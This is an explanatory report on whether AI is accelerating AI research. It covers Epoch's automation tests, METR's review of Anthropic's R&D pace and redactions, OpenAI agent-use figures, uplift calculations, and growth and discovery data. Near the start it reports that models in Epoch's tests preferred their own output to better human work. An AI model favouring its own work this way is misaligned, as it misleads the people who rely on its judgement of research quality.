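Epoch AI has tried a more realistic test of replacement, using its own staff's work. It began with the tasks of one researcher, Anson Ho, who described the attempt in *How close is AI to taking my job?*. AI failed all of them, though Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, extended the test to other regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch sets for people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores in October, both 65 percent.

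A second round in November covered six models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

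That last weakness matters for recursive self-improvement because an AI system that can easily generate thousands of research ideas gains little from them if it cannot identify the best ones. Epoch's staff study AI rather than build it, so the result may not apply to AI companies, where an experiment often shows which idea works. The result still gives some reason to doubt that success on automatically scored problems extends to research that needs a person's judgement.

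### The quantity these tests miss

None of the tests above measures how much research effort rises when AI becomes one step more capable, which the models of recursive self-improvement require as an input. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a step is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and self-improvement sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

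METR's trials compared developers working with and without AI, so they measured the total effect of the tools available at the time. A twofold uplift could have built up evenly over many generations of models, or most of it could have come from the latest one. The feedback would be much stronger in the second case, but a trial of a single generation would give the same result in both. Comparing trials from different years does not isolate the latest generation's contribution, because the developers, tasks and ways of using AI also changed.

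Uplift also applies only to the labour in research effort. If labour makes up a third of that effort and σ is one, each point would have to make researchers about 52 percent more productive to raise total effort by 15 percent. If σ is below one, the required gain is larger.

Tests of replacement have tracked progress between models more closely, but only on selected tasks. A higher score on code optimisation does not show how much more research a company could do. General capability scores are also an unreliable guide. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, yet Hong found a 17-point gap between them on Epoch's own work. Two models with the same measured capability could therefore add quite different amounts of research effort.

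### Experiments that could measure it

Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises productivity. A company could randomly assign its researchers a newer or an older model and compare what they achieve. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people would refuse to take part than in METR's second trial.

Such a trial would need models that were far enough apart on the index. If it were as precise as METR's estimate for its new developers, which had a margin of error of about 12 percent either way, it could not distinguish a 9 percent gain from a 15 percent gain between models one point apart. With models eight points apart, it could measure the average gain per point to within about 1.6 percentage points, but it would not show whether the gain was increasing.

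In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed a different experiment, which would test whether a shortage of computing cancels the benefit of extra labour. Companies would give research teams randomly varied amounts of labour and computing. The table shows how much research effort would rise if a team got more labour but no more computing, assuming the two start out equally important.

| Extra labour | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
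|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 1.00 times | 1.33 times | 1.41 times | 1.46 times |
| Ten times as much | 1.00 times | 1.82 times | 3.16 times | 4.33 times |

Doubling a research team would show whether extra labour helps at all, but would barely distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 2. A tenfold increase would distinguish them clearly, but few companies could spare that many researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead, which would make large increases much cheaper. The result would apply to research that AI can already do, and might miss bottlenecks in other research.

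Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. METR also recommends surveying managers, who decide how much to spend on AI tools and may judge the gains more accurately than the people using them. Managers' answers would still be opinions, and the table suggests that estimating σ would require very precise answers.

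Cunningham and colleagues would also like to see tests of how much progress AI companies get from each extra dollar spent on people, on agents, and on people working with agents. The tests would use real problems in training language models instead of benchmark questions. If companies repeated them with each new model, the results would show whether a more capable AI added more research effort than the last one.

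## What has been observed inside AI companies

The trials that Cunningham and colleagues propose would need a company's cooperation, as would the simpler approach of examining the company's own records. METR examined Anthropic's records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI is responsible for most of the increase.

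### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. The team neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

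The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Most of the team thought it likely. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

The team was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

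### How METR measured the pace

The main public evidence is the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic calculates it the same way as Epoch's public index but adds results from internal tests. METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to each.

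Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum thread (dprkay, 2026), gives the recent rate as about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Across that range, Anthropic would have made between about 13 months and nearly three years of progress at the old pace in a single year.

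Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in how fast scores rise. Scores from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the internal models rule this out, and that adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But there may have been both a jump and a faster rise. When dprkay had Claude redraw the graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well.

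The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Benchmark tuning therefore complicates the comparison between companies, but it does not necessarily exaggerate Anthropic's own acceleration. Saturation is another problem, because a test that the best models nearly always pass can't show how much better the next one is.

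### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material, according to Bot Mutiny, includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

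Readers can still examine the AECI scores, which are some independent evidence of a faster pace. They have much less evidence for the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration to AI. The finding about bottlenecks also depends on material that Anthropic withheld. These two conclusions matter more than the pace itself for deciding whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration.

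Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one of its team members had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions.

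### Anthropic's reports on its own progress

In February 2026, Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 and its earlier models posed very little risk from automated research. METR reviewed the argument and agreed about the level of risk, but thought the evidence was inadequate. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of the other evidence was not public.

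By August, Anthropic was saying that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had also become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating. In the private version of its report, Anthropic was more equivocal. It put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

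Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the threshold, although the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

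METR's main estimate is inconclusive because it compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. That period may have been a slow one for Anthropic.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and internal systems, but people may still decide what to build, and programming is only part of research. The amount of code per person is a little more informative, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the average for 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

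In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) works out what it might mean for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, coding and other work are equally important, and AI speeds up only the coding. If σ is one, the uplift to researchers is

U = 8^0.5 = 2.83.

The uplift hardly changes with σ, staying between 2.75 and 3.07 for values of σ from 0.5 to 3. If coding and other work are poor substitutes, researchers with fast AI will soon have all the code they can use and move their time to other work. Writing eight times as much code would then require AI to make coding far more than eight times as fast, which would also free a lot of time. If the two are good substitutes, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code.

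The quality of the code matters more. AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, which lowers Kwa's range to between 2.33 and 2.66. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the uplift is only about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write code of little value because AI makes it so easy to write. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

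That uplift applies to people's work, but research also needs computing. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing to the power 0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. This fits Anthropic's claim in August that its research was significantly faster but not twice as fast.

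### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how much its researchers use AI agents. In mid-August, the research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over a working year, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day.

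Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that the value of coding-agent use at the company had recently been doubling about once a month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long. These figures show that researchers find agents worth using, at least when their employer pays. But a day of an agent's time may produce much less or much more than a day of a researcher's.

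OpenAI's data on results are more useful. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of several lengths. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of agents' output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing had also grown significantly, so AI may not be the only cause. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments reported falling attendance, and one ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

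OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing used for coding inference rose a hundredfold in the six months to July. The size of this increase depends mostly on how small the share was at the start. A rise from 0.1 to 10 percent would make AI labour a significant research cost, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.1 percent would leave it negligible.

Even the larger share would not imply a strong feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that inference would have to make up at least half of all research spending for the loop to sustain itself.

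### Reports from the staff

Anthropic's employees have reported large gains from using AI. Heavy users on its staff reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to figures that an online commenter, wunan, quotes from the company's November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5. In a staff survey in March 2026, the median was 4x. In informal Slack polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

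These numbers come from different groups answering different questions, so they do not form a proper trend. The Slack polls were emoji votes, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for a fourfold uplift. AI would have to help Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked without AI but did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. In April, Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level.

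A smaller gain could still matter by making more experiments worth running. In METR's interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for faster progress.

### Cotra's tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted evidence, thinks the staff may be about right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she calculates that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be making Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive.

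The calculation starts with training computing, which has not sped up. A model's capability depends on training computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. Let c be the growth rate of computing, s the old growth rate of efficiency, and m the factor by which algorithmic progress has sped up. For the overall pace to double,

c + m·s = 2·(c + s), so m = 2 + c/s.

Cotra puts m at 2.5 to 3. This formula implies that computing contributed 50% to 100% as much as algorithms. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain, she then uses a range of 2 to 3.

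Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two are equally important and σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is one, research effort is proportional to the square root of their product. To increase research effort two to three times without more computing, a company needs four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. AI therefore has to supply more and more labour to maintain the faster pace, so the uplift must now be higher than when the acceleration began. Cotra guesses it is about tenfold, which she compares to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

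We can use Jones's equation to check that guess. The table shows the uplift to labour that a company would need to maintain different speed-ups, assuming that λ and β are both one and that algorithmic efficiency tripled every year before the acceleration.

| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Uplift needed at the start | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 7 | 12 |
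| 2.5 times | 6 | 14 | 32 |
| 3 times | 9 | 27 | 81 |

The calculation gives a reasonable answer, a tenfold uplift, if algorithmic progress has run at twice its previous rate for about five months. But if it has run at three times its previous rate for six months, the calculation requires an 81-fold uplift, which is hard to believe. In that case, either ideas run out more slowly than this example assumes, or AI labour did not cause all of the speed-up.

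The result also depends on how much weight labour is given. Using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 lowers the range from between 4 and 9 to between 3.5 and 7.4, while a weight of one third would raise it to between 8 and 27. If σ were 0.5, with labour and computing equally important at the start, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, so a speed-up of 2.5 or 3 would need some other cause.

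Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August is hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift. If Claude did that part without using any human time and gave no help with the rest, and if people moved to the remaining work, research labour would rise only 1.8-fold when σ between tasks is 0.5. Under the same assumptions, a tenfold rise would require AI to do at least 68 percent of the work. Claude does help with work that people lead, and it improved between August and October, so the two figures do not strictly contradict each other. But for Cotra's tenfold figure to be right, AI would have to speed up nearly everything researchers do, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

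Cotra's calculation also isn't separate evidence that AI caused the acceleration, because it relies on METR for that claim. The agreement with the Slack polls is suggestive, but the polls are weak evidence. In the other direction, Kwa's uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast if algorithms and computing previously contributed equally to it. Kwa's estimate was for the spring, covered only coding, and is at the low end of what METR found plausible for October.

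### Other explanations for the acceleration

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the offering could be the largest ever. A company preparing such a sale has an interest in appearing to improve quickly, and Anthropic chose which evidence the public would see. But its interests were mixed, because crossing the threshold in its own safety policy would bring unwelcome attention. Its public report in August gave a more cautious impression than the private one. METR also kept control of its methods and conclusions. Commercial interest is a good reason to discount the staff's enthusiasm, but it does not explain the rise in benchmark scores.

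A change in training methods might explain it. In late 2024, AI companies began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's public index began to rise about twice as fast at that time. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and coding agents were not yet good enough for anyone to credit them with the first acceleration. Anthropic may simply have reached the same stage a year later.

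This is a strong objection to attributing all of the acceleration to AI. It may also partly explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, since OpenAI's faster progress began during METR's baseline period. METR accepts that other causes were important in late 2025. Its view that AI became the main cause during 2026 could still be right, but most of the evidence that might settle the question is redacted.

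The gains may also be narrower than the index suggests. Reinforcement learning and the benchmarks both favour tasks with checkable answers, so Anthropic could double its pace on such tasks while improving more slowly at deciding which research is worth doing.

### Faster tools or a self-sustaining acceleration

Experts disagreed about how to interpret AI's growing role in research before these figures existed. At a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some participants expected a path to full automation, while others saw only an extension of ordinary software tools. Figures on code and agent use fit both views, because they measure how much researchers use AI but not whether models improve faster as a result. METR's evidence does address the pace of improvement and, despite its uncertainties, makes some real acceleration at Anthropic likely.

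A single improvement in AI tools would speed up algorithmic progress only temporarily. In the example where λ and β equal one, suppose AI doubles research effort once and then stops improving, while the company's other research inputs keep growing as before. Algorithmic progress is at first twice as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast after six months and 1.2 times after a year. If progress has been twice as fast for many months, and AI has caused most of that increase, its contribution to research must have kept growing.

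That would still not make the acceleration self-sustaining, because Anthropic's outside inputs kept growing too. Kwa notes that computing has been tripling each year, which alone multiplies yearly research effort by about 1.6 under Greenblatt's formula. The observed pace could come from a feedback loop that strengthens the effect of new chips and staff but would fade without them.

Davidson thinks METR's findings show fairly clearly that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he expected, since AI is already better at such research and improving faster than he had realised. He considers them weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards with a fixed stock of chips. If the acceleration came mostly from reinforcement learning, AI added less labour than METR believes, but research effort produced more progress than expected. Davidson points out that a sceptic who accepts the faster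 pace must therefore still raise their estimate of the strength of one link in the loop.

Another year of scores would help show whether progress at Anthropic has moved to a lasting faster pace or is still accelerating. If it stays at 29 AECI points a year, that would suggest a lasting step up. If the pace doubles over the year, scores will rise by about 42 points. After six months, the two paths would differ by only about 3 points, which is hard to detect because, by dprkay's reading of the graph, two versions of what appears to be the same model can differ by more than 1.5 points.

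Scores alone would not separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff, so companies would also need to publish how fast those inputs had grown. In November, OpenAI began to report some of the relevant figures together, including spending on agents relative to human labour, how researchers divide their time, and a capability index for its own models. If that index showed a second acceleration, after the one in 2024, nostalgebraist's explanation would no longer be enough.

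## What growth and discovery data show

The evidence from Anthropic covers one company over less than three years. Growth statistics cover whole economies over much longer periods, so they provide a separate check on whether progress can accelerate, although changes take longer to appear in them.

### The long record

Michael Kremer's finding that growth was once roughly proportional to population relies on population estimates going back a million years. Kremer also compared five regions that rising seas had cut off from one another by about 10,000 BC. By 1500, the landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The population of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This pattern fits the view that more people produce more ideas, but the regions also differed in climate and resources.

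The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that history consists of three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, with growth in each new period at least a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Another jump of that size could make the world economy double in days or weeks. In 2020 David Roodman of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy instead fitted a single accelerating curve, with random shocks, to 12,000 years of estimated output. Output reached infinity in 2047 in the median projection, which Roodman took as a warning that growth may be less stable than it looks.

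Roodman's curve implies a feedback that has operated throughout history, while Hanson's jumps could have had separate causes. Two transitions are very few to learn from, and the old data are too poor to settle which account is right. Estimates of world population in the year 1 range from about 170 million to 400 million. Nobody recorded output at the time, so researchers usually multiply population by a guess at income per person.

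Modern data are much better, and they don't show the same pattern. World output has grown several-fold since the 1960s, but its growth rate has fallen from about 5 percent a year to about 3. In the United States, income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, making the average person about twenty times richer, without any lasting acceleration. Charles Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, points out that many inventions of that period, such as better scientific instruments, also automated part of research. Partial automation of research has therefore happened before without raising the long-run growth rate.

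Trammell and Korinek reply that constant growth is a recent anomaly, since the world economy clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of this evidence, one commenter accepts that growth accelerated in the past but would add at least 20 to 40 years to Roodman's projection, because slow periods tend to persist and growth has been fairly stagnant for about 40 years. The commenter also suspects that population growth drove the earlier acceleration, in which case the acceleration won't resume by itself.

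That last explanation can account for both records, because the feedback between population and ideas faded once population stopped rising in step with output. The long record therefore somewhat supports the idea that AI systems working as researchers could restart the feedback, but it provides no evidence that AI can do that work.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, looked for signs that growth was about to accelerate sharply. He defined "singularity" as growth above 20 percent a year, a much weaker condition than infinite growth.

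The underlying model has two inputs, slowly growing labour and rapidly improving "information capital", such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is above one, information capital can make up for scarce labour. Information capital's share of income then rises towards 100 percent, and growth keeps accelerating because the economy increasingly consists of machines producing more machines. Nordhaus applied six tests to American data from before the generative AI boom.

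| What the test looks for | Why it would matter | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above one | Machines could make up for scarce workers | Unclear, with estimates close to one |
| Rising productivity growth | Output would be accelerating | No, growth had slowed |
| A rising share of income going to capital | Machines would be doing more of the work | Yes, but about a century from takeoff |
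| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Machines would be producing more machines | No |
| Information capital rising as a share of all capital | The fastest-improving machines would be taking over | Yes, but more than a century from takeoff |
| Productivity gains that official figures miss | Statistics might undercount digital goods | No sign in industries that use information technology |

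In the paper's introduction, Nordhaus tentatively concludes that the singularity "is not near" and offers the tests as an early warning. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since adopted the six indicators, and also predicts that interest rates would rise greatly during a takeoff.

Two of the tests look somewhat more positive now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of nonfarm business output at 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47.3 percent for everything else. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share reaches about 80 percent. If the non-labour share rises by about half a point a year, as capital's share did in Nordhaus's data, it will take about 65 years to reach that level. High profits can lower labour's share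 without any automation, and profits per unit of output at nonfinancial companies rose 18.7 percent over the year.

Information capital is also growing quickly. Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that spending on data centres and their computers and communications equipment has reached about 2.5 percent of American GDP. Other private investment has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24.

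These tests could miss an acceleration that starts in research. Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. The tests therefore measure whether machines are replacing workers across the economy. AI could greatly speed up its own development before capital's share of national income changed much.

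### American productivity in 2026

Nonfarm business output per hour rose 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, slightly above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported the rise as 2.1 percent, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It also revised growth in the third quarter alone from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, but a single quarter is an unreliable guide.

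Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent over the previous twelve years. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson sees an AI-driven revival. Fortune (2026) quotes him on a small group of "power users" who automate whole sequences of work and finish weeks of work in hours. Carollo and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve, think most of the improvement has causes that predate generative AI, though they expect AI to have large effects eventually. The timing so far supports their view, since the period of faster growth starts almost three years before ChatGPT appeared.

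If AI is already raising productivity, the gains should appear first in the industries most exposed to it. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) compare industries such as finance and information with less exposed ones such as construction. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends have changed little over time. They suggest watching for a widening gap between the two groups.

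How little people use AI at work helps explain the small effect. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI's share of American work hours rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. If AI made people 25 percent more productive during those hours, total output per hour would be about 1.4 percent higher. Spread over the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is less than 0.6 percentage points a year.

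Surveys of firms fit this picture. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues reported in 2026 that around 80 percent of some 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity over three years. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes another survey, of American executives, that found wide but shallow adoption. The executives reported productivity gains, but the measured gains were smaller. The gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs. A formula like Acemoglu's, which counts only cost savings on existing tasks, would therefore miss much of the benefit these firms describe.

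AI's contribution is hard to isolate in national accounts. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the accounts have no line for AI. In their main model, AI is associated with higher productivity, but the estimate is early and indirect. Even the revision from 2.1 to 2.4 percent was more than four times the 0.07 percentage points a year that Acemoglu's formula gives, so aggregate data are too noisy to confirm or rule out an effect that small.

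AI's effect on spending is easier to see. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one where data-centre investment had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra investment was worth 1.3 percent of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. The construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Higher share prices, which encourage people to spend, brought the total to 0.6 percent.

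These gains come from building and buying, and would largely disappear if the boom ended. Furman sees some signs that AI is also making workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large".

### What investors expect

Investors have reason to act on an acceleration before it appears in GDP. Economists often relate interest rates to expected growth with an equation that Trammell and Korinek also use. In simplified form, it is

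real interest rate = δ + η·g,

where g is expected growth in consumption per person and δ is people's impatience. η (eta, a different quantity from the one in Tadepalli's model) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders have to offer them more. If δ is 1 percent and η is one, expected growth of 2 percent implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent implies a rate of 11 percent.

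Long-term American government bonds have not yielded 10 percent since the 1980s. Bond investors evidently aren't confident that explosive growth is coming, but they may still think it possible. A one-in-ten chance of 10 percent growth instead of 2 percent would raise expected growth, and hence the interest rate, by only 0.8 percentage points. Government borrowing, inflation or the data-centre boom could hide a change of that size or cause a similar one.

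Share prices suggest that investors are more optimistic, at least about a few companies. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half.

The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and may invest twice that in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that the spending implies an expected productivity boom of 170 percent in the AI sector.

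A boom in one sector does not necessarily lead to explosive growth across the economy. Under Hulten's theorem, a 170 percent productivity gain in a sector that made up 3 percent of the economy would produce a one-time increase of about 3 percent in total productivity. The calculation also assumes that companies have judged their investments correctly. Jessica Wachter acknowledged in an interview with The Capitol Forum that companies could be mistaken.

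### Have discoveries sped up?

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for changes in the pace of public discoveries, whether people or AI made them. It reports a sharp acceleration in finding software security flaws, a likely one in mathematics, and no clear one in making algorithms more efficient. The table gives some of its figures up to August.

| Record | Before 2026 | 2026 |
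|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by late June |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by early August |
| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by early August |
| New papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Solutions to Ben Green's list of 100 mathematical problems | Just under 2 a year | 3 by mid-August |
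| Software gains in the Stockfish chess program | About 50 Elo points a year | No sign of acceleration |

AI was responsible for much of the increase in the first two rows. METR confirmed that AI found at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws. But people also spent far more looking for flaws. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose much less. One database recorded 45 percent more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more exploited flaws. Exploitation can come months or years after discovery, so the gap may narrow.

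In mathematics, the number of papers is a poor measure of progress. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found no increase in results per paper and no fall in errors in theorems since 2022. Output per author had grown, but mostly because papers had more co-authors.

Lists of open problems are a better measure, but the results are mixed. METR found some acceleration in solutions to the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, though their dates are uncertain. It found a possible acceleration on Green's list and no clear one on a list of computational geometry problems. When METR counted, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 26 years, too few to show a trend. AI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, in November. Two solutions within three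 months are strong evidence of acceleration at the top of the field, even though AI companies deliberately targeted famous problems.

METR also quotes Anthropic's account of its work on the Riemann hypothesis, in which an employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR warns that such accounts can hide the expertise that goes into choosing problems, training models and checking answers. Still, they suggest that AI can do more than carry out an expert's plan.

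The most surprising result is that progress in algorithms did not accelerate, because work on algorithms most resembles AI research. METR examined seven public records, including image-recognition contests and programs that solve scheduling problems. AI had contributed to two of them, and in one it cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23 percent. But neither contribution clearly changed the long-run pace of progress. METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", since AI companies report using their own models to make software more efficient.

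Secrecy is one possible explanation, since companies have good reason to hide better training methods. Anthropic also limits how much its public models help develop frontier AI. Alternatively, AI may find fewer improvements where people have already optimised the code for years. The apparent doubling of progress at Anthropic fits the first explanation, but it could also come from better data or reinforcement learning, which these records would not capture.

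### When ideas outrun testing

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a finished proof. In most sciences, someone has to run an experiment, so if AI speeds up only the early stages of research, testing can become the bottleneck.

Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and AI raises the number it proposes from 40 to 400. The laboratory can be more selective, so its success rate may improve, but it still tests only 20. If one idea in ten used to work, even perfect selection could raise its yearly successes only from two to 20. To exceed 20, it would need faster or cheaper experiments.

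This is one reason that striking discoveries don't necessarily speed up economic growth. Another is that their value often doesn't appear in GDP. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be sold, and repairing a security flaw mostly prevents a loss. Medical advances could transform people's lives while adding little to measured growth, and Conversable Economist suggests that such benefits may matter more than the economic ones. When a discovery does lead to a product, the weak links elsewhere in the economy still affect how much total output rises.

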